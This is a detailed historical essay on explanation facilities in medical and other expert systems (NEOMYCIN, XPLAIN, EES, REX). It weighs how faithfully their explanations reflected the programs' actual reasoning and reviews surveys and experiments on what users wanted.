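Clancey illustrates how the strategy uses the medical knowledge with a meta-rule for pursuing a hypothesis, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks in the classification for anything labelled as an unusual cause and finds the gram-negative rods, the Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. It adds them to the differential and pursues each in turn. If a disease has no unusual causes listed, the meta-rule does not apply. The same meta-rule therefore covers every disease, whereas MYCIN would have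 needed something like Meta-Rule 002 for each.

The questions also follow a more recognisable order. In a sample case from Clancey and Letsinger, the program is considering meningitis caused by *Cryptococcus*, a fungus that is a particular risk to people with leukaemia. Before asking about leukaemia, it asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a "no" would answer several narrower questions at once. It uses Rules 343 and 395, which also produced the confusing WHY answers about steroids. The program then considers *Coccidioides*, another fungus in the same group, and asks whether the patient has been anywhere that it is common.

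### Explanations that state the strategy

Hasling and colleagues rebuilt WHY and HOW around the tasks and meta-rules. They wanted a program that could explain, for example, that its question about medicines in general was meant to find out about penicillin, and that it put general questions before specific ones when possible. MYCIN could have given only the first half of this explanation.

Their sample consultation concerns a 42-year-old woman, again called Mary, with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The first part of each WHY answer gives the task that the program was carrying out, and the second gives the condition that made this question suitable for the task:

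| Question | Task | Why this question |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How severe is the headache? | Characterising the latest finding and developing the differential | Severity is a characteristic feature of a headache |
| 4. Does Mary have a fever? | Deciding whether she has an infection | Fever is strongly associated with infection |
| 14. Has a biopsy ever found granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue)? | Deciding whether she has tuberculosis | Granulomas make tuberculosis more likely |
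| 17. Has she been in hospital recently? | Completing the picture from her medical history | Some general questions that could help remain unasked |

Questions 4 and 14 both come from the task of testing a hypothesis, but from different meta-rules. The physician can see that one answer rests on a strong association and the other on more modest evidence. If the physician asks WHY repeatedly, the explanations move up through the tasks. After the question about severity, the next two answers are that the program is thoroughly considering recent findings and that it is gathering the patient's main problems.

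The user could also type ABSTRACT to get the same reason without the medical details. For the headache question, the program then displayed an explanation that an available piece of information is a characteristic feature of the finding under consideration. A student could apply this explanation to a cough or a rash.

HOW lists the steps that have carried out a task. When a user asks how NEOMYCIN is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, it lists the rules about risk factors, neurological signs and weakened defences that it has applied, the rule about granulomas that it is applying now, and what it will do next. Four of the eight lines report that the program thoroughly considered, or will thoroughly consider, recent findings. These lines are accurate, but a physician would learn little from the repetition.

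### How closely the explanations followed the program

NEOMYCIN recorded each task when it started and each meta-rule that succeeded, together with the disease or finding involved and any question that resulted. WHY and HOW used these records, so their answers described the strategy that the program had carried out. If an answer gave testing for tuberculosis as the reason for a question, that task had led to the question. MYCIN's record could connect a question to a rule and a goal, but it did not include the plan. NEOMYCIN's explanations were therefore faithful to more of the program's behaviour than MYCIN's were.

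This worked only where the meta-rules were in control. Hasling and colleagues found that when a LISP function acted on its own, or when one medical rule silently called another, the result did not fit the tasks and the program could not explain it properly. They turned two of these functions, one for obtaining new data and one for applying rules, into tasks with their own meta-rules. Clancey reports that by 1986 the meta-rules controlled every request for data and every inference, and the program no longer used ordinary backward chaining.

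Some of the extra detail did not help most users, such as the explanation that the program was asking a question because its rules had failed to settle the matter. In the version Clancey describes in 1986, explanations left out tasks that only applied rules and included tasks that shifted the program's focus, such as from a list of diseases to one disease. Physicians saw a shorter account than the full record, but every step in it had taken place.

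In one respect, NEOMYCIN's explanations were less closely tied to its code than MYCIN's. MYCIN translated ordinary rules into English from the code that ran, but the conditions of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules were originally written in LISP that the explanation program could not interpret. Programmers therefore wrote a separate English phrase for each meta-rule, with blanks for the finding and the disease. If someone changed a condition without updating the phrase, the explanation would describe the old meta-rule. Hasling and colleagues mention no case of this. Clancey's group later rewrote the conditions in a logical language that the explanation program could read, then compiled them back into LISP to keep the program fast.

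The wording of explanations could also obscure what the program had done. Users identified themselves as experts in medicine or in the system, and the program adjusted its vocabulary. A programmer read that a finding "triggers" a disease, while a physician read that it "is strongly associated with" the disease. A trigger is a finding that puts a disease on the differential, so the physician's version replaced a statement about the program's behavior with one about medicine. Triggers are often strongly associated with the disease, but a finding might trigger a disease because the disease would be dangerous to miss, even if the association were weak.

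NEOMYCIN also could not answer every "why". Its explanations could include the strong association between fever and infection, but not the biology behind it. Clancey had chosen to focus on strategy and disease classification, partly to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit" of justifications.

### The order of the meta-rules

The meta-rules also had an order, which NEOMYCIN could not explain. As with MYCIN's rules and clauses, some of this order was arbitrary and some reflected a principle. When the program chose a question to test a hypothesis, separate meta-rules looked for an earlier event that made the disease possible, a finding that would trigger the hypothesis, and the disease's most likely symptom. Clancey writes that he and his colleagues ordered these meta-rules arbitrarily because they had no theory of which kind of evidence should come first. If a user had asked why NEOMYCIN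 looked for a trigger before a likely symptom, the program could only have given an answer like the one about Rules 533 and 535.

Elsewhere the order did reflect a strategy. The meta-rules for refining a diagnosis had the program consider diseases at the same level of the classification before moving down to more specific ones, but only the sequence of the meta-rules expressed this strategy. The team had marked one ordering, common causes before unusual ones, as strategically significant, but the mark did not give the reason for the order.

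Hasling and colleagues left it to future work to explain the order of the meta-rules and to justify the meta-rules themselves. In 1986, Clancey still listed the reasons for the order among the knowledge a teaching program would need. He had criticised MYCIN for hiding its strategy in the way its developers used the rule language, and he conceded that "the same game can be played with NEOMYCIN".

The remaining gap was smaller, however. Not knowing why the program chose one way of testing for tuberculosis over another matters less to a student than not knowing that it is testing for tuberculosis at all. Making the order of the meta-rules explicit would have required more rules, which would also have had an order. Where the order was arbitrary, a faithful explanation could have included no reason for it, only the fact that it was arbitrary.

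It is unclear how much the strategic explanations helped anyone. Hasling and colleagues report in one sentence that trials showed people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. They do not say who took part, how many people there were or what they did. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study comparing these explanations with MYCIN's. The one reported finding is plausible, since the answer to question 14 is little use to someone who has never heard of a granuloma.

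## XPLAIN and programs that record why they were written as they were

William Swartout, a graduate student at MIT, studied the medical reasons behind rules, which Clancey set aside when he designed NEOMYCIN. Swartout worked with a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a group of heart drugs.

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. It is hard to prescribe because an effective dose is close to a toxic one, the early signs of poisoning are subtle, and patients differ in sensitivity. One danger is that digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, which makes other regions more likely to take over from the small region that normally sets the pace. If several regions set the pace at once, they can cause ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Low potassium in the blood, high calcium and damaged heart muscle also increase automaticity, so a physician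 who finds one of them gives less digitalis.

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor was the work of Howard Silverman, Stephen Pauker and G. A. Gorry, whose 1973 essay had called for programs that could explain their actions. Silverman complained in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisory* (1975) that existing dosage programs could not use all the clinical information a physician had. The new program began with a model of the individual patient. As Gorry, Silverman and Pauker describe in *Capturing clinical expertise*, it then revised its advice based on the patient's response, weighing signs of benefit against signs of poisoning.

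### What the old advisor could explain

A later version of the advisor used OWL, a programming language based on English. Swartout (1977) added an explanation facility to this version, described in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*. The program could describe in English how it performed a task in general, or what it had done for a particular patient. Like MYCIN, it produced these descriptions from its own code and a record of the run.

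For example, when a user asked the advisor how it checked calcium, it printed the steps. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium into a vein, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. Changing the 0.75 in the code would also have changed the explanation. The alternative at the time was canned text, which a programmer wrote and attached to parts of the program. Those sentences did not update when the code changed.

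The advisor did less well at giving reasons. If the physician typed "why?" when prompted for the calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. MYCIN's WHY gave the same kind of answer but also printed the rule. The physician could not learn from the advisor's answer that high calcium would lower the dose, or what calcium had to do with digitalis.

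The record of a run also contained steps of no medical interest. For a patient with myxoedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the advisor reported adding the disease to one list, removing it from another and adding it to a third. The only sign that the patient would get less of the drug was a line setting a factor to 0.67. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, calls such steps computer artifacts. The report of them was accurate, because the program did keep those lists, but he thought they would confuse a physician more than they helped.

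In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows (physicians in specialist training) to run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions were about the program's method, such as how it had calculated a figure that looked low. Others were about what its terms meant. One user, asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, wondered if "stable" covered kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. Users also asked for justifications. When one wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

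The old advisor could have answered only the questions about method. The trials were informal, however, and Swartout did not formally analyse the transcripts or report how many people took part, so the trials show that users asked for justifications but not how often.

### Knowledge that the programmer used and the code left out

Swartout argued that the programmer had the knowledge needed to justify the program's behavior but left it out of the code. The programmer knew that calcium increases automaticity and used that fact to decide that the program should check calcium, but wrote only the check. The code runs correctly without the fact. Since the code doesn't contain the reason for the check, no explanation facility could recover it by translating the code into English.

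This is close to Clancey's complaint about missing support knowledge, but Swartout proposed a different remedy, which was to have a computer write the advisor from general knowledge and record how it did so. He first planned to write these records by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too difficult. He changed his mind when he found that a computer with enough knowledge to explain a program needed little more to write it. He also made the task easier by leaving out several standard problems of automatic programming, such as choosing between alternative versions and recovering from dead ends.

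### How XPLAIN wrote the advisor

XPLAIN separated two kinds of knowledge. The domain model held facts, mostly about causes, such as that low potassium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. It also recorded that fibrillation is dangerous, but not how to avoid it. The domain principles held the instructions for what to do. Swartout compares the model to what medical students learn in their first two years, mostly in class, and the principles to what they learn afterwards by watching experienced physicians.

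His main example is a principle for anticipating a drug's toxic effects, which mentions neither digitalis nor potassium. It has a goal, which identifies its purpose, and a prototype method, which is a general procedure with blanks: if a certain finding is present, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it. It also has a domain rationale, a pattern that picks out the findings that cause some dangerous change that a higher level of the drug also causes.

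The automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, combined the two bodies of knowledge as follows:

1. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into more specific goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It looked for a principle whose goal matched, and found the one above.
3. It searched the domain model for the pattern in the rationale. Low potassium fitted, because it can lead to fibrillation through increased automaticity, as digitalis can. So did high calcium and damaged heart muscle.
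4. It filled in the method once for each match, which gave it an instruction to reduce the dose if potassium was low, and similar instructions for the other two findings.
5. It made the parts of each instruction into new goals, such as determining whether potassium was low, and repeated the process until only built-in operations like multiplication remained.

The Writer stored every goal beneath the one it came from, together with the facts it had matched. Swartout calls the resulting tree the refinement structure. Its lowest level is the working program, and the levels above it record how the program came about.

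The separate instructions for each finding did not cover patients who had two, so the Writer treated handling both findings together as another goal. One principle allowed it to apply the dose reductions one after the other if the findings made each other's effects worse and neither caused the other. If one did cause the other, two reductions would count a single problem twice. The principle also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a constant, because repeated subtraction could have produced a dose below zero.

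In one printed example, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. A second finding with the same constant would lower the dose to 0.16.

### Asking why about potassium and calcium

In Swartout's sample dialogue, the new advisor asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?". The program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause a change to ventricular fibrillation, so the program will reduce the dose if it finds low potassium.

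The physician enters 3.7, and the program asks for the calcium level. Asked why again, it gives a shorter answer. It leaves out the link to fibrillation, which it has just explained, and points out that it treats calcium in the same way as potassium. The old advisor's answer to the same question looks thin beside it:

| | Old advisor on calcium | XPLAIN's advisor on calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the question | To check sensitivity due to calcium, as a step in beginning therapy | To anticipate digitalis toxicity |
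| Medical reason | None | High calcium increases automaticity, as digitalis does |
| What the program will do | Not mentioned | Reduce the dose if calcium is high |
| Level that counts as high | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

To build such an answer, the explanation routines started from the step the program was carrying out and found the goal above it in the running program, which supplied the opening sentence. They then looked up the domain rationale behind that goal and translated it into English, filling the blanks with the facts the Writer had matched. The method supplied the last sentence. Nobody had written a sentence about potassium and fibrillation. Swartout attributed the improvement mainly to the refinement structure, since the routines that produced the English were simple.

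When a user asked afterwards how it had determined that calcium was high, the program gave the patient's level, 13, and the threshold, 11. This was an improvement for anyone checking the program's reasoning, because MYCIN's HOW command never showed its 0.2 cut-off.

XPLAIN could also leave the computer artifacts out of its explanations. Whoever wrote a principle could mark a step as of interest only to programmers, and the explanations for physicians then omitted it. Someone maintaining the advisor could switch the explanations of those steps back on. The mark applied to every piece of code that came from the principle, so nobody had to annotate each piece separately.

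Asking "why?" a second time could still produce the old style of answer. When the physician asks why the program wants to know about a particular abnormal rhythm, it first explains that digitalis may cause this rhythm, which is a highly specific sign of poisoning. If the physician asks again, it replies that it is assessing digitalis toxicity and that one step is to assess the highly specific signs. This has the same form as the old advisor's answer about calcium, because the principle behind the higher goal contained no domain rationale for the program to translate into an explanation.

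### Was the reason the real one?

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, notes that the Writer wrote the advisor once and the program did not change afterwards. While a physician was using it, the advisor compared a number with a threshold and, if necessary, multiplied the dose by a constant. It did not work out anything about fibrillation. The Writer had already done the reasoning given in the "why" answer.

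The check nevertheless existed because of that reasoning. If the domain model had not connected potassium with automaticity, the Writer would not have produced a potassium check, and the advisor would not have asked the question. The facts in Clancey's explanations of the meningitis rules had no such effect on MYCIN's diagnoses. XPLAIN's answers therefore accurately described both what the program was doing and how it came to be written that way. A user could still misread them, since "the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity" sounds as if the program is reasoning about toxicity while it runs.

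XPLAIN's answers omitted the conditions for combining dose reductions, which the Writer had considered but XPLAIN had no means of explaining. Suppose a patient had both low potassium and high calcium, and the physician asked why the program had cut the dose twice. The medical reason was that the two findings are independent and together are worse than either alone. The Writer had checked this, but the physician could not learn it from XPLAIN. Swartout had treated such conditions as a matter for programmers, and he conceded that this was not entirely right.

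The new advisor could display its numbers but could not justify them, just as MYCIN could not justify the 0.8 in Rule 009. When the Writer needed a constant, XPLAIN asked the developer for it. The old advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was above 10, while the examples from the new one use 0.8 and a threshold of 11. For a patient at 10.5, the old advisor would have reduced the dose and the new one would not. The new advisor also could not justify how it weighted signs of poisoning, which was 4 for highly specific signs, 2 for moderately specific signs and 1 for the rest.

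Rebuilding the advisor exposed one medical mistake. The old program treated myxoedema as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as high calcium does. In the new version, myxoedema did not fit the conditions for combining reductions, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature. They found that it slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, which makes the drug build up. The old advisor's explanation of its myxoedema check accurately described what the program did, including its bookkeeping, but nothing in it would have alerted a physician to the error.

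This is good evidence, though from a single case, that writing down reasons helps the people who build a program. It does not show that XPLAIN's users would have caught such errors. If somebody had wrongly entered in the domain model that myxoedema increases automaticity and adds to the effect of digitalis, the Writer would have produced a check for myxoedema, and the advisor would have justified the check with that false cause. The explanation would have given the real reason the program included the check, even though the medical claim was false.

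Swartout also considered deliberately inaccurate explanations, which he called white lies. Earlier versions of the digitalis program made a fixed reduction in the dose when potassium was below a threshold, while a later version reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell. A teacher might describe the threshold first because it is easier to grasp, and explain the gradual reduction later. Swartout suggested that XPLAIN could keep old versions of a program for this purpose, with a record of the changes. XPLAIN did not do this, and its explanations could omit things but were not deliberately inaccurate.

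### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout later moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where he developed the idea with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore in a project called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). They described its main prototype, the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), in 1985. PEA recommends changes of style to programs written in Common Lisp, a version of the language used for MYCIN. The user chooses whether to make the program easier to read or to maintain. PEA does not try to understand what the program is for.

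The standard example is advice to replace the instruction `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` can store one only under a simple name, while `setf` can also store one in a place that the program reaches through a function, such as the first item in a list. In a conventional expert system, this advice would be a rule, and the program could only cite the rule. According to Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, EES derived it from a general goal:

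1. The goal is to make the program easier to maintain. A general plan for improving any quality of a program turns this into the goal of applying changes that improve maintainability.
2. No plan can apply such a broad class of changes. The domain model states that every change is either local, meaning that one expression is enough to judge it, or distributed over several places. EES splits the goal in two.
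3. The domain model defines a change that improves maintainability as one whose replacement has a more general use than the original. EES puts this definition into the goal for local changes.
4. It looks for changes that fit the definition, finds two, and creates a goal for each. One of them is to replace `setq` with `setf`, for which it does have a plan.

EES added steps 2 to 4 to XPLAIN's method. To connect facts with goals, it could reword a goal using definitions in the domain model instead of relying on a pattern inside a principle. It recorded each rewording, which gave it more information to use in its explanations.

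When a user asks why PEA recommends `setf`, the program answers that it is trying to improve maintainability and that this is one of the changes that do so. If the user asks "why?" again, a program like MYCIN would move up to the next goal and explain why it was trying to improve maintainability. That would be useless here, because the user had asked for better maintainability. Most people would be asking about the statement they had just read, and PEA interprets the question that way. It gives the definition from step 3 and explains what each of the two instructions can be used for.

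PEA could do this because it kept a record of its own explanations, including what each one was meant to achieve. In the same dialogue, it defines a technical term and the user replies only "Huh?". PEA checks its record, finds that it has already tried a definition, and gives an example instead. This was an advance on MYCIN, which did not keep track of the dialogue.

Paris claims that explanations in EES are "always guaranteed to be accurate", because the system generates them from the same knowledge as the program. The guarantee covers only whether the explanation agrees with the knowledge base, not whether the knowledge is correct. PEA's explanation relies mostly on a definition that equates more general instructions with easier maintenance. PEA can explain that `setf` has a more general use than `setq`, but it cannot explain why more general instructions should make a program easier to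 maintain.

Paris admits that some programmers disagree with this advice, and argues that they most need to see the rationale. This is a fair point, because a programmer who sees the definition knows which assumption to reject, instead of having to accept or reject the bare recommendation as a whole.

### The knowledge that had to come first

XPLAIN's domain principles had the same weakness as PEA's definition. The program could describe its principle for anticipating toxicity, which is more than MYCIN could do, but it could not justify it. A physician might ask why the program lowers the dose of digitalis when potassium is low instead of recommending potassium. The published principle includes only the dose reduction and gives no reason for preferring it. Clancey's problem of where a justification should stop remained, although XPLAIN's answers went a step or two further than MYCIN's.

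Every reason also had to be in the system before the Writer could use it, and when physicians follow a rule they cannot justify, there is no chain of causes to enter in a domain model. XPLAIN let developers write part of a program by hand, but it could only translate that part into English, as the old advisor did, without justifying it. The final report on EES calls capturing the complete rationale for a system a daunting task, and the project concentrated on recording how general principles led to particular actions.

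The systems this work produced were small. XPLAIN rebuilt the parts of the digitalis advisor that anticipated and assessed toxicity. It did not rebuild the parts that assessed whether the drug was helping, adjusted the dose based on both assessments, or modelled how the body removes digitalis. The myxoedema correction belonged in that last part. Swartout expected no major conceptual difficulty in rebuilding the rest, and thought the same principles would work for other drugs with a different domain model, but he did not demonstrate either. Besides PEA, the EES group built prototypes for diagnosing computer networks and for assisting heart specialists in intensive care, which Paris describes as "demonstration-size".

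Neither Swartout's papers nor the EES final report contains a trial of the new explanations with users. The 1979 sessions came before XPLAIN and used the old advisor, with Swartout supplying the justifications in person. The printed dialogues show that the programs could answer questions chosen by their developers better than their predecessors could. They do not show whether physicians would have understood the advice better or noticed more often when it was wrong.

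The program could give reasons for reducing a dose, but it still could not tell physicians how much the timing mattered, which they might well have wanted to know. In Swartout's example, the advisor recommends at 11 p.m. that a patient should have no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg, which would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours either way hardly matter.

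The method was also of little help with existing programs, so MYCIN's developers could not have run XPLAIN over their rules to obtain the missing reasons. Swartout did consider a system that would analyse finished code and identify the principles behind it. He pointed out that it would need a domain model and principles as extensive as XPLAIN's, and that the same code might fit more than one set of reasons. He thought that once this knowledge was available, writing a new program from it would be easier than interpreting the old one. He suspected that any explanation based on an understanding of the program, as opposed to canned text, would take about as much work.

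## REX and explanations built separately from the reasoning

Michael Wick and William Thompson wanted to explain a finished program without recovering the reasons behind its code. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they argued that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained an expert system far better than its users, because they offered little more than a trace of its detailed steps. They wrote that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. This makes explanation a problem in its own right, and the program that solves it needs its own knowledge of the subject. They called their prototype REX, for Reconstructive Explainer.

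Their case rests partly on how people explain things. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, points out that experts often cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem. When asked, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook facts. Wick suggests that this freedom to use other knowledge may be partly why human explanations are so good.

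People reconstruct their reasoning because the details are gone, whereas MYCIN had a record of its run. The comparison with people shows that listeners are used to reconstructed explanations, but it is no reason to set aside a good record when one exists.

The point about added information is stronger. No selection from MYCIN's record could have explained the tetracycline rule, because the record contained nothing about teeth. XPLAIN could supply such reasons only for a program it had written. But REX left the expert system unchanged, as Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues noted in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), so it could in principle serve existing systems.

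Davis had wanted designers to plan for explanation from the start, but Wick saw a further advantage in letting them choose whatever reasoning method works best. If that method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can present a simpler one that leads to the same answer.

### How REX built an explanation

Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe REX as a chain of separate modules. Combined with the description by Barzilay and colleagues, the process runs as follows:

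1. The expert system solves the problem in its usual way and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues to pass on, taking the restrictions of the problem into account.
3. The explanation module consults its own store of knowledge about the subject, which consists mainly of causes and effects and is completely separate from the expert system's knowledge. It searches this store for a path that leads from the input data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached and that justifies the clues.
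4. Another module translates the path into English.

Wick calls the path the line of explanation, to distinguish it from the expert system's line of reasoning. The two lines share the data, the conclusion and any clues that pass the filter. Between those points, REX's explanation could differ from the expert system's reasoning, and Wick describes the task as reconstructing "plausible connections" between elements of the original reasoning.

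The filter therefore largely determines how faithful the explanation can be. The more clues it passes on, the closer the explanation has to stay to what the system did, and if it passes on few, almost any medically acceptable route to the same answer will satisfy the search. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further with a tool for explaining plans for machining metal parts. It used no trace of the planning and instead built lines of reasoning that could have led to the plan.

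### A good argument for a bad conclusion

The danger is clearest with a rule already known to be faulty. Rule 383, from Davis's TEIRESIAS session, supports identifying an organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae if it entered the blood through the gut, but never checks its stain or shape.

Suppose somebody attached a program like REX to MYCIN, and Rule 383 led MYCIN to support this family for a round, gram-positive organism. The physician then asks for an explanation:

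- *The rule trace* would display Rule 383 and its three clauses. A physician who knows the family could see that none of them concerns the stain.
- *The reconstruction* might be that Enterobacteriaceae normally live in the gut, that gut bacteria can pass into the blood, and that an organism which entered there is therefore likely to belong to this family.

Every statement in the reconstruction is true, and the reconstruction is a better medical argument than the rule. But it would also make the error harder to notice, because nothing in it indicates that MYCIN ignored the stain, and a physician could reasonably assume that the program had checked something so basic.

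Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, state the opposing principle, which they call fidelity. For users to trust an explanation, it must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explanation facility has to generate its text from the same knowledge that solved the problem. They reject canned text and templates, which can stop matching the program. REX's separate store of knowledge has a similar weakness. If somebody added the two clauses missing from Rule 383, the reconstruction for an ordinary gut infection could stay exactly the same.

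The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris worked on the explanations in PEA, the adviser on Lisp style, and these did not simply replay the program's steps. They also wanted explanations to follow normal conversational patterns and depend on what the user already knew. But they would not allow an explanation to draw on knowledge that had played no part in producing the advice.

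### Wick's answer

Wick does not address the objection directly in 1994, but he does argue that a separate explanation could expose errors. He writes that most people have noticed a mistake in their own work while explaining it to someone else, and that an expert system could benefit in the same way if it used the explanation to reconsider its reasoning. He is thinking particularly of rules that a system has learned from experience, since trying to justify one might reveal exceptions that the learning process missed.

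With Rule 383, for example, if the explainer had stored the fact that Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative rods, and received the findings that this organism was round and gram-positive, it could detect the contradiction. That would be better than the rule trace, which leaves the physician to notice what is missing. But the filter would have to pass on the stain and shape even though Rule 383 had not used them. The explainer would also have to look for evidence against the conclusion, because a search that stopped at the first plausible path would produce only the argument about the gut. Wick offers the idea as a possibility and reports no test of it.

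He also suggests that a system could place more confidence in a hypothesis that several methods support. This is reasonable if the methods are independent, as when two physicians examine a patient without consulting each other. But a program that starts from the answer and looks for a route to it is not independent. It is like a physician who has been told the diagnosis and looks for findings to support it. Counting its success as further evidence would raise the system's confidence without making the hypothesis more likely to be right.

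According to Wick, researchers were coming round to this general view. Participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over whether explaining was a task on the same level as solving the problem, and most participants at the 1993 workshop accepted that it was. The 1993 workshop was more cautious about reconstruction itself. It concluded that reconstruction raised difficult issues and removed the need for access to the system's method only "for some classes of user".

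### Students, debuggers and physicians

That qualification matters because different kinds of users lose different things. A student who asks why an alcoholic might develop meningitis wants to learn some medicine. If the diagnosis is right, a true account of bacteria reaching the lungs and then the blood answers the question, whether or not the program used it.

REX would not help the same student much with a question about method. It searches for a path to an answer it already has, so the path contains no abandoned hypotheses and no reason for asking one question before another. NEOMYCIN's record of its tasks would be more useful because it describes the diagnosis as it proceeds.

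A reconstructed explanation can mislead someone looking for a fault. In Davis's session, the expert traced the unwanted *Pseudomonas* conclusion to a missing rule. A program like REX would have looked for the best medical case for *Pseudomonas*. It might well have found one, since *Pseudomonas* is a gram-negative rod like the patient's organism, but this would not have brought the expert any closer to the missing rule.

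A physician deciding how to treat a patient needs medical reasons, as the student does, and a bare rule does not provide them. The physician also has to notice when the program is wrong, as the debugger does. Lacave and Diez say one of the main reasons for having explanations is that, without them, users could not reject a wrong recommendation.

Reconstruction can help here, because a physician can check a medical argument against their own knowledge and may find that it does not fit the patient. But if the reconstruction replaces a bad reason with a good one, the physician cannot detect the bad one from the explanation. Physicians with no specialist to ask, for whom the team intended MYCIN, would be the most exposed to this problem.

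Wick himself distinguishes explanations of the world, such as how the heart works, from explanations of a decision, which describe the steps taken to solve a problem. A reconstruction is legitimate as the first kind, but it misleads users who take it for the second, and the phrase "the program concluded this because" encourages that mistake. It would be safest for physicians if the system presented the reconstruction as reasons that support the conclusion and kept the rule trace available beside it. The argument for separate explanations therefore supports adding them to the rule trace, but not replacing it.

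### Letting the reasoning fill in the explanation

Barzilay and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of a separate explanation without a second round of reasoning. They thought developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like Explainable Expert Systems because these required an abstract description of the knowledge that the system did not otherwise need. They objected that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's work to find its causal chain, so whoever wrote the explanations had to reproduce the specialist's reasoning as well.

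In their design, the specialist writes the expert system in the ordinary way, and a second person designs a simpler model of the subject to explain it. The expert system fills in this model with the facts of the case as it reasons. They used this design for the Security Assistant, a program that helps software engineers choose protections for valuable data.

In their example, a malicious user might alter a database. The system can find no direct defence, since nobody can disable every program that can edit a file, so it looks for what makes the attack possible. The user must first gain illegal access, so a defence against illegal access also protects the database. A printed explanation for a site called Ramstein follows this chain in reverse. It recommends security measures because they prevent illegal local login, which may enable illegal access, which may enable somebody to modify the data.

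The links in this explanation come from the run, which makes it more faithful than a path found afterwards, but it still simplifies. Inside the expert system, the relation between a defence and the damage it prevents also includes the defence's location, the places where it works, and any other damage that would cancel it. In the model for explanations, the same relation connects only the defence and the damage. That is easier to read, but it leaves out what would make the defence fail, which an engineer relying on the defence would want to know. Barzilay and colleagues derived the model from a small collection of explanations that an expert might give to non-experts, so its omissions reflect what people usually mention.

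### What physicians asked for

None of these designs shows what users wanted from an explanation. The most often cited evidence on that is a survey by Teach and Shortliffe, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981). The MYCIN team's figure of 200 physicians appears to refer to this survey, but the published analysis covers 146.

Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and completed the questionnaire before the course began. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%. Almost half of the combined group had no experience with computers. Respondents marked how strongly they agreed with 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, and Teach and Shortliffe converted the answers to a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

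| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

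Explanation ranked first, and the physicians disagreed about it least. Answers on this part of the questionnaire did not differ noticeably with type of practice, years of experience or familiarity with computers. The result is therefore less likely to have come only from the enthusiasts who had signed up for a course, although the 88 people in the random sample who never replied might have felt differently.

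The ratings in the table suggest that these physicians wanted a program to explain itself but did not expect it to be free of errors. A natural reading is that they wanted explanations to help them decide when to overrule the program, which would require explanations that expose its mistakes. However, the questionnaire did not ask for their reasons, and they might equally have wanted to learn something or to have an answer ready for a patient.

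The survey also doesn't favour either side in the argument over REX. Both a rule trace and a reconstruction could satisfy a demand that the program explain its decisions, and nobody asked the physicians to choose between them. The rating of 0.64 for simulating physicians' thought processes shows moderate interest in a program that reasons as they do, but not whether they wanted it to report its reasoning accurately. The physicians also rated descriptions on paper, without seeing any explanations.

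### Which explanations changed people's minds

In a later laboratory experiment, described in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of an expert system. They compared three types of explanation: traces like MYCIN's, justifications like XPLAIN's, and accounts of strategy like NEOMYCIN's.

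Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes the most. This fits Clancey's and Swartout's complaints about rule traces and supports Wick and Thompson's view that users want more than a list of steps. The study had only twenty auditors, who worked in a laboratory without real clients, so the ranking of the three explanation types is more credible than any estimate of how much each one helps.

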